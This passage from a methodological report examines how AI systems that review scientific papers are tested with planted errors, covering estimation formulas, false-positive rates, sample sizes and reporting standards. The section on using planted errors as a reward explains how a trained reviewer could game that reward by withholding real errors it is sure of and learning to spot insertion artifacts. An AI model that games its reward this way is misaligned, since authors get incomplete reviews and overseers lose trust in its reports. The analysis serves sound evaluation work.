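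A tester can apply the formula to each type of error separately and add up the results. Litvak suggests a similar way to estimate the true mix of errors. If reviewers catch 10% of a certain type, the tester assumes there are ten times as many as they report. Estimating each type separately can change the total a lot. Suppose a reviewer catches nine of ten planted typos and one of ten planted unsupported claims, and also reports nine natural typos and two natural unsupported claims. Pooling the types gives 11 × 20/10 = 22 natural errors, while separate estimates give 10 + 20 = 30.

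But the estimate of 20 unsupported claims in that total depends on the reviewer having caught one planted claim. If it had caught two, the estimate would have been 10. If it had caught none, the formula would divide by zero, and Litvak expects the method to fail for now because there are types of error that no system catches. Separate estimates still assume that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally easy to find, which is doubtful if difficulty varies as much within a type as it did in the Pascal programs.

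The formula also requires n to count only real errors. The best system in Litvak's test made roughly 441 unmatched comments. If all of them are correct, the formula gives 441/0.71 ≈ 621 natural errors, or 62 per paper. If only a quarter are correct, it gives about 16 per paper. Nobody checked these comments, so we can't choose between the two estimates.

Another version of the method uses the overlap between two reviewers instead of planted errors. In an example from Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count*, a company knows of 20 bugs, and outside users find 4 of those and 16 others. The users seem to find 20% of all bugs (4/20), so the estimated total is 20/0.20 = 100. This assumes that the bugs the company knows about are no easier for the users to find than any others. If both groups miss the same hard bugs, the estimate is too low.

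It is too high if the two groups tend to look for different things. In tests on planted errors, leading reviewer systems differ in what they catch, though they don't seem to be complete opposites. Zubeldia and colleagues compared which astrophysics errors Skepthical and Claude Code caught when given the same long instructions, and found a correlation of only 0.27. For errors in citations and in numerics, the correlation was about 0.04, so knowing that one system had caught an error barely helped predict whether the other had. It is unknown whether the same is true of natural errors.

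### How many complaints are right?

A detection rate doesn't count false complaints, so a system can raise it by making more comments. In Litvak's test, the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning caught 66 errors with 704 comments, while Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227. An author might prefer Claude's feedback, depending on how many of GPT-5.5's extra comments were right.

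Like Litvak, Nguyen and colleagues left unmatched comments unchecked, while Son and colleagues counted them all as false.

Zubeldia and colleagues instead examined complaints about clean copies. GPT-4.1 first extracted the clear complaints from each review, leaving out tentative ones and matters of interpretation. The next step depended on the type of complaint. Two models read the cited papers, a program repeated the arithmetic, Skepthical's mathematics module tested the formulas, and three models voted on general complaints. Each complaint was judged a confirmed issue, a false positive or ambiguous. A reviewer could therefore get credit for finding a real flaw in the original paper.

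The false-positive rate was the share of a system's complaints that were clearly false. In astrophysics, it was below 9% for every system except two small open models. In machine learning, six of the other nine systems had rates below 10%, and three had rates between 11.5% and 22.7%. Skepthical had 3 false complaints out of 106 in astrophysics and 4 out of 99 in machine learning. Mathematics accounted for half of all false positives in both fields.

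The 3% false-positive rate excludes tentative complaints and counts ambiguous ones in the total but not as false, so it doesn't mean that the other 97% of complaints were right. The three models that voted on general complaints often disagreed, and no human checked their verdicts.

Comparisons between systems are still useful, especially for seeing what a better detection rate costs. The table shows GPT-5.5 with three sets of instructions.

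| Instructions | Astrophysics: errors caught | Astrophysics: false complaints | Machine learning: errors caught | Machine learning: false complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| Short (471 words) | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| Long (5,946 words) | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |

In astrophysics, the short instructions score best on planted errors, but they also produce five times the false-positive rate of the long ones. Claude and Gemini had a similar problem with the short instructions there, as 19% of Claude's complaints and 27% of Gemini's were false.

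False-positive rates can also mislead. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 had a higher false-positive rate with the long instructions than with the single sentence, although its false complaints fell from 12 to 9. The rate rose because total complaints fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69.

Nguyen and colleagues gathered some evidence from real users by putting OpenAIReview online with Claude Opus 4.6 and letting them vote on 27,587 comments about 1,100 papers. Users liked 407 comments and disliked 283. A language model then sorted the disliked comments by why users probably disliked them, and the researchers checked a sample.

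| Probable reason for the dislike | Comments |
|---|---|
| The comment was false | 109 (38.5%) |
| The comment was correct, but the author dismissed it | 63 (22.3%) |
| The problem was trivial | 49 (17.3%) |
| The comment demanded unreasonable detail | 43 (15.2%) |
| The system had misread the file | 18 (6.4%) |
| Unclear | 1 (0.4%) |

These votes show that a comment can be correct and still annoy an author. A test that plants typos would give credit for some of the comments that users disliked as trivial. The votes don't measure precision, because users voted on only 2.5% of the comments and could have liked some false ones.

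### Prevalence and papers without complaints

Precision also depends on prevalence, or how common errors are in the papers under review. Suppose an editor uses a system that flags 70% of papers with a serious error and 10% of papers without one. The table shows what happens with 1,000 submissions.

| Flawed papers | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Precision | Flawed papers among those not flagged |
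|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 88% | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% | 30 of 840 (3.6%) |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% | 3 of 894 (0.3%) |

The system is equally good in every row. In general, if a share π of papers are flawed, and the system flags a share d of flawed papers and f of sound ones, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

A test in which every paper has a planted error can estimate d for those errors, but it can't estimate f, and the tester chose π. So its results don't give the precision an editor should expect.

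The 10% in this example is a share of sound papers, but the false-positive rate that Zubeldia and colleagues report is a share of complaints. The two rates can differ greatly when a system makes several complaints per paper. In astrophysics, Skepthical's three false complaints were under 3% of all its complaints, but if they concerned three different papers, 20% of the papers received a false complaint.

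The last column of the table shows how safe it is to trust a paper that the system didn't flag. This also depends on the detection rate for natural errors. If the system catches 41% of flawed papers instead of 70%, the middle row has 59 flawed papers among the 869 it didn't flag, or 6.8%. An editor relying on the planted score would expect about half that risk.

If a paper has several errors, the system is less likely to miss all of them. With k errors and an independent chance d of catching each, the chance of missing every one is (1 − d)ᵏ. At a detection rate of 41%, this is 59% for one error and 12% for four. Zubeldia and colleagues found that detections of planted errors within a paper were roughly independent. Detections of natural errors may not be, because several errors can come from the same misunderstanding, and a system that can't recognize it may miss them all.

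If a system never catches a type of error, the lack of a complaint is no evidence that a paper is free of it. No system flagged the preregistration statements that Litvak deleted as missing, so an editor who receives no complaint about preregistration learns nothing about it from the review.

Reviewer systems usually find something to criticize. Nguyen and colleagues ran them on machine-learning papers that the research community had received well or badly, judging by citations, awards and referees' scores. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made an average of 15.8 comments on the well-received papers and 22.2 on the badly received ones. An editor would have to decide which comments were serious before passing any paper.

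### Passing and failing

Missing an easy planted error should lower an editor's confidence in a system more than catching one should raise it. Suppose the editor thinks a system is equally likely to be good or poor at finding natural errors. Suppose also that a good system has a 95% chance of catching an easy planted error, such as percentages that add up to 115, and a poor one has a 60% chance. Catching the error raises the probability that the system is good from 50% to 61%, while missing it lowers the probability to 11%.

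The rates are invented, but passing is weaker evidence than failing whenever almost all good systems and many poor ones would pass. With hard errors, the reverse is true. If a good system catches a certain error 30% of the time and a poor one only 2% of the time, a catch raises the probability that the system is good from 50% to 94%, while a miss lowers it only to 42%. Hard errors are therefore worth including, but insertion artifacts do more damage to them. If an artifact lets poor systems catch the error 30% of the time as well, a catch is no evidence of ability.

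Some real systems have clearly failed to find planted errors. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, caught 1.7% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in machine-learning papers and missed nearly all of the blatant ones. Training on reviews evidently didn't teach it to check a paper. Natural errors would have to be very different from the planted ones for the model to find them reliably, which seems very unlikely.

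But a low score can also come from the setup. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11% on machine-learning papers with the one-sentence request and 51% with another setup. Anyone who had tried only the one-sentence request would have had good reason to reject that setup, but not the model.

A system that does badly on planted errors may still be good at another task. Nguyen and colleagues found that Reviewer3, a commercial system that makes a few high-priority comments per paper, caught only 26.5% of the errors they planted, while OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 71.6%. They also paired well-received papers with poorly received ones and checked which paper in each pair drew more comments from a system. The poorly received paper drew more comments in 80% of pairs with Reviewer3 and 83% with OpenAIReview. Counting comments is a crude way to judge a paper, and citations and awards are imperfect measures of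 quality. Still, the large difference in detection rates is a poor guide to how well the two systems separate strong papers from weak ones.

### What planted errors are good for

The main practical advantage of planted errors over collections of natural ones is that the tester knows the answers, which makes scoring much easier. Scoring still takes judgment, though. A member of Zubeldia and colleagues' team judged 132 detection decisions for an astrophysics paper without seeing the AI judges' verdicts, and agreed with them on 127. In the other five, the AI judges had accepted a catch that the human rejected, so the detection rate was 34.8% according to the AI judges and 31.1% according to the human. A bias this small matters little when systems' scores are far apart, but it could change which system ranks higher when they are close.

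Testers can also make a new set of planted errors whenever models may have learned the old one. Litvak believes that publishing the psychology test ended its usefulness, but that finding ten new papers would be straightforward. Planting errors is cheap. Zubeldia and colleagues paid 87 cents for a model to plant 177 errors in astrophysics papers and about $40 for 180 errors in machine-learning papers. Running the reviewers and judging the results brought the totals to $522 and $411. These figures don't include the time experts need to check that the planted errors are valid. New papers also aren't necessarily a fair sample, since the planting software couldn't process 7 of the 24 astrophysics papers that were short enough to use.

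Grading errors by difficulty is less dependable. Pooling the capable systems, Zubeldia and colleagues found that detection of citation errors rose with severity. In machine learning papers, the systems detected 22% of subtle citation errors, 31% of clear ones and 52% of blatant ones. For general issues in the same papers, the rates were 71%, 45% and 81%. The "subtle" general issues included typos, which are minor but easy to spot, while the "clear" ones included mismatches between methods and results. Testers who want to grade difficulty have to measure it by testing reviewers, and the result may change when the reviewers improve.

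Planted errors are most useful for comparing two versions of a system, because both can be tested on the same errors. Even so, small differences mean little. In Litvak's test of 100 planted errors, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 and the newer Opus 4.8 caught 52. If the two results are treated as independent, that gap is about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.8 also made fewer comments (227 compared with 310), so it may have become more selective rather than worse.

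The instructions can also decide which system scores higher. With the short instructions instead of the long ones, GPT-5.5 nearly matched Skepthical in astrophysics. A developer comparing two versions should therefore try more than one prompt with each and count false complaints as well as errors caught.

### Using planted errors as a reward

A developer could train a reviewer by rewarding it for each planted error it catches. Training on planted bugs helped CriticGPT catch natural ones, but people rated its critiques as a whole during training, and a reward that counts only planted errors would teach a reviewer something different.

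If unmatched comments cost nothing, the reviewer should report everything it can think of, because any comment might match a planted error. To prevent this, the developer could subtract a penalty c for each comment that matches no planted error. If a match earns 1 point and the reviewer thinks there is a probability p that a comment will match, commenting pays only when

p > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(1 + c)

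With a penalty of 0.25, the reviewer should comment only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance of a match.

This creates a worse problem, because p is the probability that somebody planted the error, not the probability that the paper is wrong. Suppose a paper has a planted wrong sign and a false lemma that the authors believe. A reviewer that reports both scores 0.75 points, while one that reports only the sign scores 1. The reviewer therefore has a reason to leave out the lemma even when certain that it is false.

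Training would therefore reward the reviewer for telling planted errors from natural ones, which it could do well by detecting insertion artifacts. A reviewer that had learned this perfectly would score very well on planted errors but make no comments on an ordinary paper, because nobody had planted anything in it.

Adding clean copies to the training set and penalizing every complaint about them would have much the same effect. For most of the systems Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the complaints about clean copies were clearly false, so the penalty would mostly discourage complaints that are right or at least debatable.

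The reviewer could also learn how many errors to expect. If every training paper has exactly one planted error, training rewards stopping after one convincing find and offering a best guess even when nothing seems wrong. Training on a narrow mix of errors could make the reviewer ignore other types, as happened to some extent with CriticGPT. Rewarding confirmed natural errors too would remove the reason to withhold them, but experts would have to confirm them, and testers plant errors largely to avoid that work.

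## How can a planted-error test be made more representative?

Most ways of making planted errors more representative take experts' time, which planting is supposed to save. Testers can bring the difficulty of each type of error closer to that of natural errors by asking experts to write the errors or by reusing mistakes that authors have corrected. They can correct the mix of error types by matching it to the natural mix or by reweighting the results. Or they can leave the planted set unchanged and test the same reviewers on a separate set of natural errors to see how far the detection rates and reviewer rankings carry over.

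### Errors written by experts

In *SciReview*, a test from the 2026 ICML conference, an expert writes a short research text. A specialist in the field then plants a few errors in it and explains why each one is wrong. The rules exclude mistakes that a reader could settle by looking up a fact, false statements that nothing in the text supports, and changes that make the text incoherent. A second abstract for *SciReview* also excludes rewriting a definition so that the text stays consistent, presumably because a reader would then have nothing to catch. A reviewer has to work through the argument again to find the errors that these rules allow.

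This brings the planted errors closer to mistakes that authors believe and reason from, which are the hardest to imitate by editing a symbol. But the rules make the mix of errors less natural, because authors also misquote sources and leave contradictory numbers in their papers. The setting is also less natural, since the reviewer reads a text written for the test instead of a full paper. As in other sets, the builders used AI models to filter the errors by difficulty, so the absolute scores depend partly on the filter.

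GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. When a single false report disqualified a whole run, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini's was 45%. Experts had also rated Gemini's reviews highest overall.

The penalty disqualifies long reviews more often than short ones, even when their comments are equally accurate. If each comment has an independent 10% chance of being false, a review with five comments escapes disqualification 59% of the time, and one with 15 comments only 21% of the time. So GPT-5.4's 10% doesn't mean that most of its comments were wrong.

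Letting a model write the errors and having experts choose among them takes less work. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) describes this approach for financial documents. GPT-4o checks each error in context, then five experts remove any that would cause further, unintended errors. They also limit the number of errors per document to keep the setting realistic. But the experts can keep only the kinds of error that the model proposes.

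### Restoring errors that authors corrected

A tester can also avoid inventing errors by putting an author's own mistake back into a corrected paper:

1. Find a paper with an erratum or a revision note that identifies an error.
2. Compare the two versions and pick out the changes that fix it.
3. Put the old passages back into the new version, including any results that depended on them.
4. Use the new version as the clean copy.

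Using an error that an author really made is the best remedy for differences in difficulty within a type of error. It also makes false lemmas easier to test, because the author has already written the theorems that follow from the lemma and the tester doesn't have to invent them.

No test discussed so far seems to have done all four steps. The set of mathematics papers from Barkallah and colleagues comes closest, but it uses the papers' earlier versions unchanged. The researchers searched arXiv papers from 2023 to 2025 for revision notes that mention fixing a lemma, theorem or proposition, first with a text search and then with a small language model. They checked the candidates by hand until they had 100 papers. GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the known errors even after eight runs, whether it read the whole paper or checked separate modules.

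The notes vary in detail. One mentions only "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma. Another explains that a proof fails because the author considered only one of the two equations that define a set. That author no longer knows whether the main result is true, so there is no corrected version to put the error back into.

Barkallah and colleagues' answer key gives only the location of each error, so a reviewer can get credit for criticizing the right lemma even if the criticism is wrong. Comparing the versions of each paper would often show what the error was.

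Corrected errors could be restored from *CASIMIR* (2024), which contains 36,733 pairs of successive paper versions, mostly in machine learning and related fields, aligned sentence by sentence with the edits marked. But someone would have to separate the corrections from the many edits that only improve the wording. *Metag* (2026), a dataset of papers and reviews from one machine-learning conference, notes that the versions authors produce during review are not always public. Authors use those versions to fix the errors that referees find. Restored errors therefore share the usual bias of known errors, and they also leave out mistakes that nobody could repair.

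A model's memory of its training data also complicates these tests. According to *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026), which covers EU law, Internet standards and retracted science, the datasets it measured lack the notices that reveal the errors. A model that has learned the wrong version may be less likely to flag a restored error because the error is familiar. By contrast, remembering the original paper helps a reviewer find an ordinary planted error.

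### Matching the error mix

To match the error mix, a tester sorts a sample of natural errors into types and plants each type in the same proportion. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of proportions are. If pₜ and qₜ are the shares of type t in the two sets and mₜ is the average of pₜ and qₜ, then

JSD = ½ Σ pₜ log₂(pₜ/mₜ) + ½ Σ qₜ log₂(qₜ/mₜ)

The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the two sets share no error types. Suppose natural errors are 50% mathematical and 50% textual, while planted ones are 90% and 10%. The averages are 70% and 30%, the two sums are about 0.126 and 0.168, and the divergence is about 0.15.

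Nguyen (2026), in *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring*, used this measure on essays by learners of English. (This is a different Nguyen from the one whose team tested OpenAIReview.) Nguyen trained a language model on real essays with their errors marked, had it write new ones, and compared the error types in the real and generated essays at each level of ability. Most of the divergences were below 0.25, and in one of the three collections most were below 0.10. In another collection, missing punctuation made up 31% of the errors in the generated essays but 14% in the real ones.

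The generated essays also generally had fewer errors per 100 words than real ones. The divergence doesn't measure this difference because it compares only proportions, so a tester has to report the number of errors per paper separately.

The detection rate can differ a lot between two mixes even when their divergence is low. In the example with mathematical and textual errors, the divergence is 0.15. A reviewer that catches both types equally often has the same detection rate on the planted and natural mixes. One that catches 80% of the mathematical errors and 20% of the textual ones has an overall rate of 74% on the planted mix and 50% on the natural one.

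Small samples can also make two identical mixes of errors look different. Suppose a tester sorts 100 planted and 100 natural errors into 62 equally common categories, the number on Litvak's list. Chance alone would produce a divergence of about 0.27. Using fewer, broader categories reduces this noise but hides differences within each category.

The main difficulty in matching is obtaining the natural sample. For machine learning, the obvious candidate is the set of mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues found by using GPT-5 to search a random sample of papers, but a test matched to it would contain too few of the errors that GPT-5 tends to miss. Their categories also differ from those in most planted sets, so someone would have to recategorize one set before comparing the two.

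### Reweighting the scores

A tester who already has a planted set can keep it and reweight the detection rate for each error type by that type's share of natural errors. This corrects only for the mix of error types. In SciCoQA, the mix explained only about 3 percentage points of the 29-point gap between GPT-5's detection rates on planted and natural mismatches, so reweighting would have left most of the gap.

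Reweighting also makes the result less certain. Suppose a set has 25 planted errors of each of four types, and one type makes up 70% of natural errors. The reweighted score then depends mostly on the 25 errors of that type. If the reviewer catches half of each type, the score is about as uncertain as an unweighted score from 48 errors, although the set contains 100.

Litvak's way of estimating the natural shares is to apply the error-seeding estimate to each type. If a reviewer finds fₜ real errors of type t and catches a share dₜ of the planted ones, the estimated number is fₜ/dₜ. (Litvak calls the multiplier the inverse of the false-negative rate, but the accompanying example uses the inverse of the detection rate, which is correct.)

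| Type (invented figures) | Detection rate on planted errors | Natural errors found | Estimated natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers | 80% | 40 | 50 |
| Unsupported claims | 10% | 5 | 50 |
| Missing statements | 0% | 0 | 0/0 |

The first two rows give 100 natural errors, of which the reviewer found 45, so the reweighted detection rate is 45%. The third row could contain any number of errors. The true rate is 22.5% (45/200) if the papers lack 100 necessary statements, and 4.5% (45/1,000) if they lack 900. The reviewer's output would be the same in each case, so the true rate cannot be calculated from it.

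Litvak's deletions show that blind spots like this exist, but a system can also miss every error in a category by chance if the category contains few errors. Litvak's 100 errors are spread over 62 categories, which leaves one or two in each. Even if the best system's true detection rate were 71% in every category, we would expect it to miss every error in about ten of them.

Planting more errors per type would reduce that problem. If a reviewer misses all 30 planted errors of one type, the reviewer's true detection rate for that type is probably below about 10%. But the test doesn't measure how common that type is in real papers. Until people have searched a sample of real papers for it, the tester can only show how the overall score would change under different assumptions about how common it is.

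### A natural set beside the planted one

Testing the same reviewers on natural errors, with the same instructions and scoring, can reveal a gap in performance whatever its cause, even one nobody has thought of. It is also the only direct check on whether rankings on planted errors carry over to natural ones. The tester should report the agreement among strong systems separately, because in *SciCoQA* the planted and natural sets agree well across all 22 models, but the rank correlation among the eight strongest is only 0.42. Of the 28 possible pairs among those eight, 17 have the same model ahead on both sets, nine have different models ahead, and two are tied on the natural set.

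The natural set can be smaller than the planted one, but 92 errors are too few to detect a ten-point gap reliably. Let p be a reviewer's detection rate on planted errors and q its rate on natural ones. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of errors needed in each set is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

For rates of 55% and 45%, this is 7.85 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390. A larger planted set reduces the number of natural errors needed, but only up to a point.

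| Gap, for rates near 50% | Natural errors needed if the sets are equal | With 543 planted errors | With unlimited planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 95 | 52 | 48 |
| 10 points | 390 | 300 | 195 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | No number is enough | 785 |

A tester needs roughly 200 to 400 natural errors to detect a ten-point gap between results on natural and planted errors. SPOT has 91 and the set of mathematics papers has 109. With SciCoQA's 92 natural and 543 planted mismatches, the gap must be about 16 points for a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a ten-point gap would require about three times as many natural mismatches.

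Comparing two reviewers can take fewer natural errors if both are tested on the same ones, because only the errors that exactly one of them catches separate the two. Detecting a ten-point difference takes about 230 natural errors if those make up 30% of the set, and about 150 if they make up 20%.

These figures depend on errors being independent. If catching one error in a paper makes a reviewer slightly more likely to catch the others, with a correlation of 0.05, then 45 errors in one paper provide only about as much information as 14 errors in separate papers. Zubeldia and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole papers when they calculate their margins of error.

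### What to report with the score

A natural set doesn't show how many of a reviewer's other comments are right, and a planted test can be very misleading about this. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that checks manuscripts for problems such as broken references. The program caught 67 of 68 planted errors with no false alarms. When the developers ran it on real papers and had a Claude model judge 379 of its findings, the model judged 14% correct, 60% false and the rest uncertain. The planted errors were fake citations and broken cross-references, while most of the findings on real papers came from searching for the cited works in databases.

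Comments that don't match the answer key can also be mostly right. For 20 of SciCoQA's papers, researchers checked the mismatches that models reported but the answer key lacked. They confirmed 60 of GPT-5's 70 and 48 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 51.

Checking unmatched comments takes time, but a sample is enough. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that speed, checking all 512 comments by the best system in Litvak's test would take about 81 hours. Checking a random sample of 100 would take about 16 hours and estimate the system's precision to within about ten percentage points.

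A report of planted-error results should state at least the following. Testers already have most of this information, and only the human checks and the set of natural errors add much to the cost.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which model or person planted the errors, and which tested systems use a related model | In SciCoQA, GPT-5 did 28.7 points better on mismatches it had planted than on natural ones. |
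| How many errors each filter removed, and on what grounds | In FLAWS, 5% of GPT 5's proposed errors survived and 32% of Gemini's, and all five tested models did worse on GPT 5's. |
| What share of a hand-checked sample were real errors | Nguyen and colleagues judged only 33 of 40 edits clearly valid, so a perfect reviewer would not score 100%. |
| The detection rate and number of errors for each type, with omissions listed separately | All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were deletions. |
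| Errors per paper, paper length, full instructions, tools, model version and date of the run | Different instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 11% to 51%. Providers also update some models without changing their names. |
| Margins of error that allow for several errors in one paper | One 70% detection rate for errors of reasoning apparently rests on 20 errors in two papers. |
| The result of a test for insertion artifacts | Without the paper, models kept 69% of their detection rate on SciCoQA's planted mismatches and 52% on natural ones. |
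| The precision of a checked sample of comments on unaltered papers | The program in *sciwrite-lint* caught nearly every planted error, but few of its findings on real papers were judged correct. |
| The detection rate on natural errors, and the rank agreement among the strongest systems | GPT-5 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 13.6 points on planted mismatches and trailed it by 5.4 on natural ones. |
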